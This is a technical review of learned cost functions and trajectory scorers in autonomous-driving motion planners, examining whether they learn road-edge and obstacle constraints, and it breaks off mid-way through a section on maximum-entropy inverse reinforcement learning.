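# Learned cost functions for ranking candidate trajectories in autonomous driving, and whether they recover road and obstacle constraints

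## Choosing a driving plan by scoring candidate trajectories

A self-driving car's motion planner computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, a planned sequence of positions and headings, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Many planners generate a number of possible trajectories (the candidate set), compute a number for how bad each one would be to drive, and pass the one with the lowest number to the controller. They repeat this process as the car moves and new sensor data arrives.

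The cost function is the rule that assigns each candidate trajectory a score. Engineers long wrote it by hand, but in most recent planners of this kind a neural network computes it. What counts as a bad trajectory then depends on whether developers trained the network on recorded human driving, on the verdicts of a program that checks trajectories against traffic rules, or on both. Even if the resulting car nearly always stays on the road and avoids obstacles, its cost function may not penalise leaving the road or hitting things, because other parts of the system can produce the same behaviour.

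### Sampling, scoring and selecting

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a compact version of the scheme, which they first presented in 2019. Their sampler draws a path shape (a straight line, a circular arc, or a curve that tightens steadily, as when a driver turns the wheel at a constant rate) and combines it with a constant acceleration between −5 and +5 metres per second squared. A car could therefore physically drive every candidate. The sampler uses no information about the road, so some candidates can mount the kerb or run into parked cars.

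A neural network reads the sensor data and a map, and assigns a cost to every cell of a grid covering the ground around the car. It produces a separate grid for each future time step; the stack of grids is a cost volume. The cost of a trajectory s is the sum of the cells it passes through, each taken at the moment the car would be there:

cost(s) = Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the planned position at time step t, and cₜ(sₜ) is the cost of the cell at that position and time. The planner selects the candidate with the smallest sum. Finding the minimum over all physically possible trajectories is NP-hard and far too slow in practice, so Zeng and colleagues sample candidates instead. The selected trajectory therefore has the lowest cost among the candidates, but not necessarily among all possible trajectories.

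Planners since 2024 mostly use a score or reward, where higher is better, instead of a cost. The scorer is usually a network that takes in the scene and a whole trajectory and outputs a score directly, without an intermediate grid of costs. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) defines this scheme over a fixed vocabulary, a list of trajectories drawn up in advance. DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), selects among 64 candidates, each made of eight positions and headings half a second apart.

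The alternative is to train a network to output a single trajectory that matches what a human driver did. Early end-to-end planners, which use one trained system to turn sensor data into a plan, typically worked this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, name two weaknesses: a single output cannot express that several manoeuvres would be reasonable, and it leaves nothing to compare the chosen manoeuvre with. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises its average squared distance from all their trajectories will steer between the two groups, into the obstacle.

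Zeng and colleagues trained a network that outputs a trajectory directly, using the same LiDAR and map inputs as their own scoring-based planner. After three seconds, its plans were closer on average to the human driver's position (1.92 metres away, against 2.35 for the planner), but more of them had overlapped another vehicle (1.72% against 0.78%). Scoring also lets researchers supply a trajectory that runs off the road and read its cost, which they can't do with a network that only outputs a trajectory.

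### What the scorer receives

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and records where they bounce back as a set of 3D points, called a point cloud. Since cars move over the ground, many systems project these points onto a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which maps the area around the vehicle from above. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) used a grid 25 metres square with 25-centimetre cells, and stored in each cell the mean height of the points, the variance of their height and whether any scan had reached it. A wall or a bollard appears as a cell with high variance, but flat tarmac and flat grass look much alike.

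An HD map provides a detailed prior record of lanes, boundaries, signs and signals, which the laser does not supply. Zeng and colleagues draw the map into the same grid, with separate layers for features such as the road, lane boundaries and traffic lights. Not every planner has these inputs. The scorer in *CLOVER* (2026), for instance, uses four cameras and the car's own state of motion.

Training also uses the expert demonstration, a recorded trajectory of a human driver that developers treat as an example of good driving. Each recorded moment contains only one, which gives no direct information about whether a trajectory half a metre to its left would also have been safe. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* starts from this shortage.

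### Penalties and constraints

A constraint rules out a trajectory entirely, whereas a penalty adds a finite amount to its cost, which other terms can outweigh. Suppose a car has a stopped van ahead and a grass verge to one side. Each time step adds 1 to the trajectory's cost if the car is in a road cell, 8 if it is in a verge cell and 50 if it is in a cell occupied by the van. Each metre by which the trajectory falls short of 20 metres adds 1 more.

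| Candidate | Cell costs over four time steps | Cost of lost progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Pass over the verge | 1 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Carry straight on | 1 + 1 + 50 + 1 = 53 | 0 | 53 |

The car drives over the grass. An engineer can raise the cost of a verge cell to 20, which brings the verge trajectory's total to 23 and gives braking the lowest cost. But if the van is so close that the car cannot advance at all, braking costs 4 + 20 = 24, and the verge trajectory again has the lowest cost. A constraint against leaving the road rules out the verge trajectory before any totals are computed, so the car brakes in both cases. However, if the candidate set does not include braking, the same constraint leaves only the trajectory through the van.

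Real cost functions contain such trade-offs, sometimes odd ones. Zeng and colleagues hand-designed a baseline cost that assigned 0 to road cells, 255 to cells covered by a detected object and 100 to all others. Under that rule, three time steps off the road are penalized more (300) than one time step inside another vehicle (255). Their learned cost volume is also finite, because they clip every cell to between −1000 and +1000.

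Current planners that appear to enforce constraints often enforce something weaker. In *Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one network ranks the candidate trajectories and another estimates the probability that each will leave the drivable area, where the car is allowed to drive. The planner discards every candidate whose estimate exceeds 0.2, but if that removes them all, it ranks the full set. Because the filter constrains only the estimate, a trajectory that would leave the drivable area still passes if the network estimates the probability at 0.1.

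Similarly, a scorer that multiplies predicted scores can turn an absolute constraint into a penalty that other scores outweigh. NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, multiplies a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision by one factor for avoiding collisions and another for staying in the drivable area. A trajectory that leaves the drivable area gets zero, however much progress it makes. Li and colleagues' scorer predicts those factors as values between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives one candidate 0.9 for staying on the road and 0.9 for everything else, and gives another 1.0 and 0.75. The products are 0.81 and 0.75, so the scorer ranks the first candidate higher despite its lower score for staying on the road.

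### From hand-written costs to trained scorers

Driverless cars were scoring candidate trajectories before they used deep learning. Boss, the car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, generated trajectories towards a row of goals at a fixed distance down its lane, each shifted sideways from the centreline by a different amount. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that an evaluation function then picked the best trajectory based on obstacles, kerbs, speed, curvature and deviation from the path. Wulfmeier and colleagues objected that designing such functions takes extremely detailed knowledge of the domain, and instead learned the cost from human driving. They applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the cost that would explain observed behaviour, to more than 25,000 short trajectories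 by 13 drivers of a converted golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. Their cost map covered only static surroundings, whereas the cost volume of 2019 included moving traffic by adding future time steps.

Around 2024, hand-written rules began to return to the field as a source of training labels. Hydra-MDP (Li et al., 2024) ranks a fixed vocabulary of trajectories with a scorer trained to reproduce the outputs of several rule-based evaluators. ZTRS (Li et al., 2025) drops the imitation of humans entirely and trains on simulation results. Other recent systems, including DrivoR, generate new candidates for each scene and score those.

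### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test compares a single plan with a recording, without using the plan to move the car. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, so an error changes what the sensors detect next.

The traditional open-loop measure, distance from the human's trajectory, is a poor guide to closed-loop driving performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared it with closed-loop driving scores for seven methods and found no significant rank correlation (−0.36, p = 0.43). *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined drives by one planner in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM and found that plans from drives with a collision were closer to the human path than plans from completed drives (a median of 1.2 metres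 away, compared with 2.0 metres).

NAVSIM's rule-based score does better. Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark. Eight methods is a small sample, and the two rankings still differ. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area and ranked third on NAVSIM overall, but it came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which lost it points for driving too slowly.

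The gap between benchmark and simulator results is wider for turns at ordinary junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four released planners whose planned turns succeed in 86–95% of NAVSIM cases. When these planners drove turns in three simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, even under a more lenient rule. DrivoR, which chooses by scoring candidates, passed 13%, 38% and 54% in the three simulators. Across all six released planners in the study, 38–48% of failed turns ended because the car left the road. NAVSIM's recorded frames lie on a human driver's path, whereas a car driving itself can reach the junction with its heading a few degrees off. NAVSIM's later version adds views from nearby positions, but a planner's input still never reflects the consequences of its own plan.

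It is hard to judge a cost function from closed-loop failures alone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator's dynamics and chance. A car may also run wide because none of its candidate trajectories was good, even if its cost function was sound.

### Four reasons a car might stay on the road

To judge whether a learned cost function has recovered road and obstacle constraints, we can compare two trajectories in the same scene that are alike except that one crosses the road edge or passes through an obstacle. We need to know whether the cost function rates that one worse, whether the difference is large enough to outweigh any gain in progress or comfort, and what in the training produced the difference. We can't answer these questions by counting how often a car leaves the road, because a low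 count can come from the cost function, the candidate set, the map input or rules that developers supplied during training.

The candidate set probably explains much of why selected trajectories stay on the road. Boss built all its on-road candidates around the centreline of its lane, so even a bad evaluation function would have been unlikely to choose a path off the road. Newer generators learn from human driving, and most of their candidates also stay on the road. Li and colleagues report that 8.9% of the candidates from one planner, MeanFuser, leave the drivable area on NAVSIM's training scenes, as do 15.8% of those from another, DiffusionDrive. A MeanFuser candidate picked at random would therefore stay within the drivable area about 91% of the time. On the test scenes, MeanFuser's own selections leave the drivable area in 2.8% of cases, and a separately trained scorer reduces this to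 about 2%. Selection helps, but comparing these rates with the 8.9% gives only a rough idea of how much, because the scenes differ. The candidate set also limits what any scorer can achieve. In just under 1% of test scenes, all eight of MeanFuser's candidates left the drivable area.

A map can also account for much of a planner's lane-keeping. One baseline from Zeng and colleagues has no learned cost and instead follows the lane's centreline, adjusting its speed to the vehicle in front. Only 0.64% of its three-second plans touched a solid yellow line, compared with 2.99% for the learned cost volume, though the baseline was much worse at avoiding other vehicles. Good lane-keeping by a planner that uses an HD map is therefore weak evidence that the planner has learned what a road edge is from human driving.

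Rules used in training are easy to overlook because they aren't visible in the finished planner. Zeng and colleagues compared their learned cost with the hand-made one using the same sampler, which controls for the candidate set. The learned cost reduced the share of plans in collision within three seconds from 2.21% to 0.78%. This is good evidence for the learned cost, but it doesn't show that demonstrations alone produced that cost, since training also required a wider cost gap between the human's trajectory and any sampled trajectory that broke a traffic rule or hit another vehicle. Scorers trained on a rule checker's labels rely even more on supplied rules, and demonstrations may contribute very little to the penalty they learn.

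A penalty may be reliable only for trajectories like those the scorer was trained on. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) froze trained scorers and searched for trajectories that would score higher than the planner's own. The search made driving worse when the scorers had been trained on a fixed vocabulary of trajectories, because they were accurate on those candidates but much less accurate on others. A scorer trained on freely generated trajectories remained reliable, at least while the search stayed near the planner's proposals. A cost function can therefore rank a set of candidates well and still accept a bad trajectory just outside that set.

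## From point clouds and maps to a cost for each candidate

A scorer can penalise crossing a road edge only if its input shows where the edge is, and the penalty changes the plan only if some candidates cross it. The inputs and the candidate set therefore limit what training can achieve. These limits are easy to see in the Neural Motion Planner (NMP), the LiDAR planner of Zeng and colleagues, because it stores its costs in a grid that can be inspected.

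### The Neural Motion Planner from input to plan

NMP takes as input the last ten LiDAR sweeps, which cover about one second (a sweep is one full turn of the scanner). The car moves during that second, so the system first converts the older points to coordinates centred on the car's current position. A parked van then appears in the same place in all ten sweeps, while a moving van appears in a slightly different place in each, so the network can infer its speed. With five sweeps instead of ten, the share of plans that collided within three seconds rose from 0.78% to 0.93%.

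The system next divides the space around the car into voxels, cubes 20 centimetres across. The voxel grid extends 70.4 metres ahead and behind, 40 metres to each side, and from −2 to 3.4 metres in height. A voxel holds a 1 if it contains a LiDAR point and a 0 otherwise. Each sweep produces a block of 704 × 400 × 27 voxels. Zeng and colleagues stack the ten blocks into a BEV grid of 704 × 400 cells with 270 values in each. Treating time and height as layers of a flat image lets the network use 2D convolutions, which compute each output cell from a small patch of neighbouring cells and need far less memory and computation than 3D convolutions.

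The HD map's layers add more values to every cell, including one for the road, so the network doesn't have to find the road edge in the point cloud. It could produce an adequate penalty for leaving the road just by copying the road layer into its output with the sign reversed.

All these layers enter a backbone, the shared part of the network that turns raw input into features. It has 18 convolutional layers in five blocks and combines features from several resolutions, so the values for each spot reflect both fine detail and the wider surroundings. One branch uses these features to detect other vehicles and predict their positions. The other scales the features back up to 20-centimetre cells and outputs the cost volume, which consists of seven grids spaced half a second apart and reaching three seconds ahead. The recordings don't contain the correct cost of any cell, so training compares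 the human's trajectory with sampled ones.

The planner does not use the detected vehicles when it selects a trajectory. Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024) point out in *QuAD* that nothing guarantees that side outputs like these agree with the plan. For example, NMP can put a box around a van and still give the cells under it a low cost.

Clipping the costs at ±1000 keeps the values from drifting and makes training easier to tune. The volume holds almost two million costs, but scoring a candidate takes only seven lookups and a sum, so the planner can compare many candidates in real time.

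### What the inputs leave out

LiDAR returns thin out quickly with distance. If a scanner is two metres above flat ground and its beams are one degree apart, neighbouring beams hit the ground about 1 metre apart at a distance of 10 metres, and almost 11 metres apart at 30 metres. Most of the 20-centimetre cells in that larger gap contain no points, even if the road there is good.

Wulfmeier and colleagues had this problem with their grid of mean height, height variance and visibility. A plain convolutional network gave unreliable costs where returns were sparse. A version that pooled neighbouring cells filled the gaps more smoothly but lost the exact position of small features. A network that ran both kinds of processing in parallel predicted the human drivers' paths best. Training on maps of the same place from several viewpoints also helped, since a patch of ground with few returns in one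 map may have many in another.

A cell can also be empty because an object hides it from the scanner. A laser return shows that the line between the scanner and the reflecting point was clear, but not what lies behind that point. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, argue that a list of points loses this information. In NMP's grid, a zero can mean either air that a beam passed through or space hidden behind a lorry. Hu and colleagues restore the difference by raycasting, which means tracing each beam through the voxels. They mark the voxels along the beam as free, the last one as occupied, and all others as unknown. Adding this input significantly improved the accuracy of a leading object detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded drives. NMP's network could in principle infer the hidden areas, since the scanner always sits near the middle of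 the grid, but it would have to learn the geometry from examples.

Wulfmeier and colleagues' visibility layer supplies some of this information directly. The hand-written cost they used for comparison treated every cell without LiDAR data as impassable, which is cautious but can block good road that lies between two beams.

Holes in the ground are harder still, because a beam that clears the near rim of a trench may hit the far wall or the bottom, or may not return at all. In a grid of ones and zeros, the trench can then look like a gap between beams. A grid of mean heights shows the drop if enough beams reach the bottom. But height variance is high only at the rim, so a rule that rejects only high-variance cells would accept the flat bottom of a wide pit. An HD map doesn't help if the trench was dug after the map was last updated.

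Cameras have a different weakness: they record the colour and texture that separate grass from tarmac, but they don't measure distance. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, place camera features on a BEV grid in two steps. For each pixel, a network outputs a feature vector c and a probability α for each of a series of depths, one metre apart, from 4 to 45 metres. The "lift" step puts a copy of the vector at every depth d along the pixel's line of sight, weighted by its probability:

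feature at depth d = α_d · c

The "splat" step uses each camera's known position and angle to add these weighted vectors into BEV cells half a metre across. If the network predicts a narrow range of depths for a parked car, the car's vectors go mostly into a few cells. Otherwise they spread along the camera's line of sight.

A second network turns the grid into a cost map, and the planner "shoots" 1,000 template trajectories onto it. Unlike NMP's cost volume, the map has no time dimension, so a cell has the same cost whether the car would reach it now or in four seconds. The map therefore can't account for a moving van leaving a cell before the car arrives.

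Philion and Fidler tested the planner by checking how often the template closest to the human's trajectory was among its ten best. The rate was 19.9% for the camera system, 28.9% for a similar network with one LiDAR sweep, and 35.4% with ten sweeps. Random choice would give 1%. This test measures agreement with a human driver and doesn't directly measure collisions or road-edge violations, so their scene recognition tests are more informative about those. For the drivable area, the overlap between prediction and truth (the area they share, divided by the area they jointly cover) was 70.8% with cameras and 74.9% with one LiDAR sweep. For vehicles it was 32.1% and 44.5%. Cameras came close to LiDAR at finding the road but were much worse at locating obstacles on it, and they fell further behind at night. The system used a single image from each camera, so these figures don't show what current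 camera planners can do.

### One point for a whole car

A car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers about 250 of NMP's cells, but the planner reads only one of them at each time step. If costs were high only in the cells a parked van fills, a candidate could pass with the car's centre 30 centimetres from the van and incur no penalty, although the car's side would be 70 centimetres inside the van. To prevent this, the network must assign high costs to empty cells around every obstacle and to road cells close to the edge. It can learn this only if each output cell depends on a large enough patch of input. Wulfmeier and colleagues sized their networks so that this patch covers the vehicle and some ground around it.

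The clearance a car needs also depends on its heading. When the car drives alongside a wall, its centre needs to stay 1 metre away, but when it drives straight at the wall, it needs 2.5 metres. One number per cell can't express both. Engineers who write costs by hand often widen each obstacle by the radius of a circle that encloses the vehicle. For this car the radius is 2.7 metres, which rules out every gap narrower than 5.4 metres. A learned cost can allow some of these gaps, because human drivers demonstrate that the car fits through them, for example between two bollards.

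In *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting*, Khurana, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how well this works with a planner based on NMP's network and sampler. On nuScenes, the planned position three seconds ahead lay inside another object in 0.03% of plans, but the car's full outline overlapped an object in 0.88%. On a larger dataset, ONCE, the two figures were 0.74% and 2.79%. The network had learned to keep the car's centre out of other objects far better than it had learned the car's size. Khurana and colleagues attribute the ONCE result to their training objective, which sums the cost at each planned position and so discourages collisions of that point rather than of the whole car.

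Another solution is to read more of the grid. *Self-Supervised Simultaneous Multi-Step Prediction of Road Dynamics and Cost Map* (2021) ranks trajectories by adding up the cost over all the cells they occupy. QuAD, the planner of Biswas and colleagues, has no cost grid. It queries a network for the probability ψ that an object will occupy a given point at a given time, and it samples such points across the car's whole outline B_t:

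collision cost = w · Σₜ (T − t) · max ψ(q), over the points q in B_t

Here w is a learned weight and T is the number of time steps, so earlier collisions receive a higher cost. Because the formula takes the maximum, clipping an object with one corner counts as much as hitting it head-on.

QuAD also stretches the outline to cover the ground between one time step and the next. NMP doesn't check this ground. At 15 metres per second its lookups are 7.5 metres apart, so a candidate could cut across the corner of a pavement between two of them. The extra checks would require millions of queries, but many candidates overlap, so Biswas and colleagues rounded the query points to a half-metre grid and queried each only once. This reduced the number of queries to tens of thousands and the planner's running time from about 700 to 250 milliseconds, but the collision rate rose from about 1% to 2% of scenarios.

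### A bounded cost can't forbid a trajectory

NMP clips its costs to a finite range, and good cells can have negative costs. Suppose one candidate hits a van at one time step, which adds the maximum cost of +1000, and passes through cells worth −500 at the other six. Its total is −2000. Another candidate brakes and spends all seven steps in cells worth −200, for a total of −1400. The planner selects the candidate that hits the van because its total is lower. Training may make such totals rare, but the network has no output that forbids a trajectory outright.

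However, bounds have the practical advantage of fixing exactly how high a cost an outside system must set to mark something as unsafe. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) limits costs to between 0 and 100. In its example, a roadside transmitter reports a red light, and the planner raises the cost of entering the junction to 100 without retraining.

This is still a penalty. By default, the planner averages the costs over time. In a six-step plan, a candidate with one flagged step at 100 and five at 20 averages 33, so it ranks above a compliant but awkward candidate that costs 40 at every step.

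### Scoring whole trajectories

A sum over cells scores each time step separately. A trajectory that switches between two lanes every second, always ending up in the middle of one, may have a low cost at each position and therefore a low total, even though it is bad driving. A scorer that takes in the whole trajectory can penalise the repeated lane changes.

DrivoR, the planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) describe in *Driving on Registers*, works this way. Its image network condenses four camera views into 64 vectors, 16 per camera, that summarize the scene. A small network turns each candidate's positions and headings into another vector, the query. An operation called attention then uses the query to compute a weighted mix of the scene vectors, with more weight on those that matter for that candidate. Kirby and colleagues examined the attention weights and found that the scorer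 relied on different cameras depending on how sharply the trajectory turned and whether it risked a collision. The part of the system that generates the trajectories relied on the front camera throughout, even for left turns.

That difference may explain why separating the generator from the scorer helps. DrivoR scored 84.7 out of 100 overall on NAVSIM when a single network did both jobs, and 86.8 with separate networks. The score rose to 90.0 when the scorer received only the finished trajectory, without the generator's internal features, and training the scorer no longer changed the generator.

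This flexibility makes the cost function harder to examine. A researcher can plot NMP's cost volume and see whether the low-cost region stops at the kerb, but can check DrivoR's scorer for a road penalty only by feeding it trajectories that leave the road. DrivoR's scoring network also applies attention among the candidates, so a trajectory's score can depend on the other candidates as well as on the scene and the trajectory itself.

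Abouelazm and colleagues chose a design between the two. They object that much of a cost volume's training goes to places the car can't reach. Their network computes costs only for trajectories the car could drive, but it gives a separate cost for each time step and for each of six possible futures of the surrounding traffic. For the first second the planner uses the highest of the six costs, and after that it uses their probability-weighted average.

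On nuScenes, an average of 0.07% of the new planner's plans were in collision, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3, an earlier camera planner with a cost volume. Part of this gain comes from a different training loss, because the new planner's rate was 0.12% with a loss like ST-P3's. The remaining gap is still large, but it isn't all evidence against cost volumes, since the image network and the method of producing candidates also changed. SparseDrive, which outputs trajectories directly and supplied the new planner's image network, had a rate of 0.08%. The difference between these two was clearer on recordings from Germany that neither had trained on, where the new planner's rate was 0.68% and SparseDrive's was 2.73%.

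The planner sorts 512 sampled trajectories into 16 groups of similar manoeuvres and blends the steering and acceleration within each group, giving the lowest-cost samples the most weight. It then ranks the blends by the costs of the samples that went into them, without computing a cost for the blends themselves. This matters for safety because the car drives one of the blends.

### How planners make candidates

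Half of NMP's paths are straight lines and a quarter are circular arcs. The rest are the steadily tightening curves, called clothoids, whose curvature κ grows in proportion to the distance ξ along the curve:

κ = πξ / a²

Zeng and colleagues draw the scale a at random between 6 and 80 metres. Twenty metres after the straight start of the curve, a scale of 80 gives a gentle bend with a radius of about 100 metres, while a scale of 20 gives a hairpin with a radius of about 6 metres. The sampler enters each clothoid at the point where its curvature matches the car's current steering angle, and it mirrors some of the curves to cover turns in both directions. The sampled accelerations spread the candidates along these paths. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the candidates range from stopping within 10 metres to travelling 52 metres in three seconds.

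Such a set omits some trajectories that drivers take. A single clothoid that starts straight can't complete a lane change, which needs a turn one way and then back. Zeng and colleagues considered one curve sufficient for such a short plan. Khurana and colleagues found that human drivers' speeds and directions in the ONCE dataset varied too widely for this kind of sampler. They supplemented the 2,000 sampled trajectories with 200 recorded human trajectories of similar speed and direction.

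A fixed vocabulary contains only trajectories that someone has driven, or close approximations to them. Philion and Fidler ran K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items and computes an average for each group, on the human trajectories in nuScenes and kept 1,000 templates. The templates are the same on a motorway and in a car park, so in most scenes many of them lead off the road and the cost function has to reject them.

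Sampling candidates around lane centrelines makes the cost function's task much simpler. QuAD takes the lane centrelines from the HD map as base paths, then varies the sideways offset and the speed, much as Boss did in 2007. This covers lane changes, hard braking and small swerves around obstacles with relatively few candidates.

Many recent planners train a network to propose candidates for each scene. DrivoR starts from 64 learned vectors and turns each into a trajectory. In training, it corrects only the proposal closest to the human's trajectory, so the others can cover different manoeuvres. DrivoR, DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser learn to propose candidates that follow the road by imitating human drivers, rather than from a map.

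DrivoR's overall score rose from 80.1 with one candidate trajectory to 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64. Using 128 brought no further gain. A larger set is more likely to contain a good trajectory, but it also gives the scorer more chances to rank a bad one first by mistake.

The variety of candidates also matters. In the red-light example of Abouelazm and colleagues, every trajectory SparseDrive proposed entered the junction, so no change to the scores could have stopped the car.

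### How a lane-bound set can hide a poor cost

Lane-bound candidates like those of Boss keep a car on the road even if its cost function has learned nothing about road edges.

Closed-loop tests by Biswas and colleagues in a motorway simulator show signs of this effect. They compared QuAD with a retrained NMP and with P3 and OccFlow, two planners that score samples using predicted occupancy grids. They also tested PlanT and CIL, which output a trajectory directly. A violation here means crossing a lane boundary, speeding, leaving the road or colliding.

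| Planner | Scenarios with a collision | Scenarios with any violation |
|---|---|---|
| QuAD | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| P3 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| NMP | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| OccFlow | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| PlanT | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| CIL | 49.0% | 92.0% |

OccFlow collided in a fifth of the scenarios, so its ranking of candidates was often badly wrong. It committed another violation without colliding in only 2.5% of scenarios. PlanT and CIL had far higher violation rates, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to the two planners crossing lane boundaries because they don't use lane-based samples. PlanT and CIL also don't score candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lane-based samples.

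Removing terms from QuAD's cost function gives more direct evidence. Dropping the term that rewards staying close to the centreline and within the lane did not change the violation rate on a set of difficult scenarios. The candidates already followed the lanes, and the remaining terms could penalise the exceptions. Removing a separate term for crossing solid lane boundaries raised the rate by 3.8 percentage points, so the candidate set alone was not enough to prevent violations.

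Kirby and colleagues report NAVSIM results for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows lane centrelines and has access to the true map and objects. It scored 99.8 out of 100 for staying in the drivable area, higher than every learned planner in the comparison, but 94.6 for avoiding collisions, lower than all but one of them. The centreline-following baseline that Zeng and colleagues tested also kept to its lane well but was weaker at avoiding obstacles.

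NMP's original sampler allows a fairer test of a road penalty because it generates many candidates without regard to the road, so the planner must rely on the costs to reject those that leave it. The choice of sampler also affects training, because a scorer trained only on candidates that stay in their lanes gets no examples of trajectories that leave the road.

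## Training the cost from expert driving

Recordings of expert driving don't include costs, so training has to find a cost function under which no other trajectory costs less than the driver's. Too many cost functions meet this condition. Even a cost of zero everywhere does, because all trajectories then tie for the lowest cost, including one that goes through a wall.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes two main ways to choose among cost functions. Early methods required the driver's trajectory to have a lower cost than every other trajectory by some margin. Later methods mostly treat driving as partly random and choose the costs that make the recorded drives most probable. Both can use demonstrations alone or combine them with other information.

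### Beating the alternatives by a margin

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, requires every alternative trajectory s to cost more than the driver's trajectory e by at least a margin m(s):

cost(s) ≥ cost(e) + m(s)

The designer chooses m(s), usually so that it grows as s differs more from what the driver did. Multiplying every cost by 100 widens every gap between costs, so the requirement would mean little if costs could grow freely. The method therefore also keeps the weights in the cost function small. It also allows some gaps to fall short of m(s), because drivers sometimes drive badly.

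To find the worst shortfall, the method subtracts m(s) from the cost of each trajectory and runs the planner on the result. If the planner returns something other than the driver's trajectory, training raises the costs along the planner's trajectory and lowers them along the driver's. In the form that Khurana and colleagues use, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = [cost(e) − minₛ (cost(s) − m(s))]₊

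where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is a hinge: once every alternative clears its margin, the loss is zero and training leaves the costs alone.

NMP compares the driver's trajectory with N randomly sampled negative trajectories, which training treats as worse, and it applies the hinge separately at each time step:

loss = maxᵢ Σₜ [ĉₜ − cᵢₜ + dᵢₜ + γᵢₜ]₊

Here ĉₜ is the cost of the cell the driver occupied at time t, and cᵢₜ is the cost of the cell that negative trajectory i occupies at that time. The margin consists of dᵢₜ, the distance in metres between the two positions, and γᵢₜ, which is a constant if the negative trajectory breaks a traffic rule at time t and zero otherwise. Zeng and colleagues give moving before a red light and colliding with another vehicle as examples of violations, but they don't mention leaving the road.

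### Two candidates at the same distance

Suppose a driver goes straight past a parked car. One negative trajectory drifts left into an empty lane, and another drifts right into the parked car. Both are 0, 1 and 2 metres from the driver's position at three successive time steps. Each cell on the driver's trajectory has a cost of 3, and γ is 10.

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
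| The driver's | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Either negative, minimum cost with distance alone | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Into the parked car, minimum cost with γ added | 3 | 4 | 15 | 22 |

With distance alone, the loss reaches zero when both negatives have a cost of 12. The network could give the collision a higher cost, but this comparison doesn't train it to. Khurana and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two candidates equally far from the expert's trajectory, one of which runs into an obstacle.

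The γ term separates the two candidates because somebody has labelled the parked car. To detect that the negative trajectory hits the car at step 3, the training program needs a box showing where the car is at that moment. Zeng and colleagues' dataset has such boxes for vehicles, ten times a second. The network doesn't receive the boxes as input, so it has to learn to recognise the car from the point cloud, but the training signal to give that cell a high cost comes from the annotation. Vehicle boxes provide no such signal for a bollard or a tree.

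Distance alone can even make the loss require a much larger cost gap for harmless braking than for a collision close to the driver's path. If another negative trajectory brakes and ends up 15 metres behind the driver, its last cell must have a cost at least 15 higher than the driver's. Without γ, the cost of the cell containing the parked car needs to be only 2 higher.

A distance margin can still produce an obstacle penalty indirectly, because one network computes the costs for every scene. When drivers in other recordings use the empty lane, training lowers the cost of cells that look like it. Drivers never go through parked cars, so cells that look like parked cars don't get that reduction. Demonstrations alone can therefore teach the network to assign higher costs to cars than to empty lanes, though the loss doesn't require the difference to be large. Zeng and colleagues say their model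 trained without γ "has no prior knowledge to avoid collision", and it did collide more often.

Applying the hinge at each step also helps put the penalty on the right cell. If NMP applied it to the totals, costs of 3, 17 and 5 for the trajectory into the parked car would satisfy the margin, since they add up to 25 and the requirement is 22, even though the cell with the car in it would have a cost of only 5. With a hinge at each step, that cell still produces a loss of 10, regardless of the costs of the other cells. Zeng and colleagues instead explain the design as a way to prevent one time step from dominating the loss.

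Because of the maximum in the formula, each update corrects only the negative trajectory with the largest loss. If training begins with equal costs everywhere and one of the negatives brakes and falls 1, 3 and 6 metres behind, its loss is 10. The trajectory into the parked car has a loss of 3 without γ and 13 with it, so adding γ changes which mistake training corrects first, as well as the size of the correction.

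### Making the recorded drives probable

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from the idea that drivers usually, but not always, choose low-cost trajectories. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match the recorded drives on average, for example in how much time the car spends on tarmac. The method selects the most random of these, which, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, adds no assumptions beyond the match itself. The resulting probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost:

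P(s) = exp(−cost(s)) / Z

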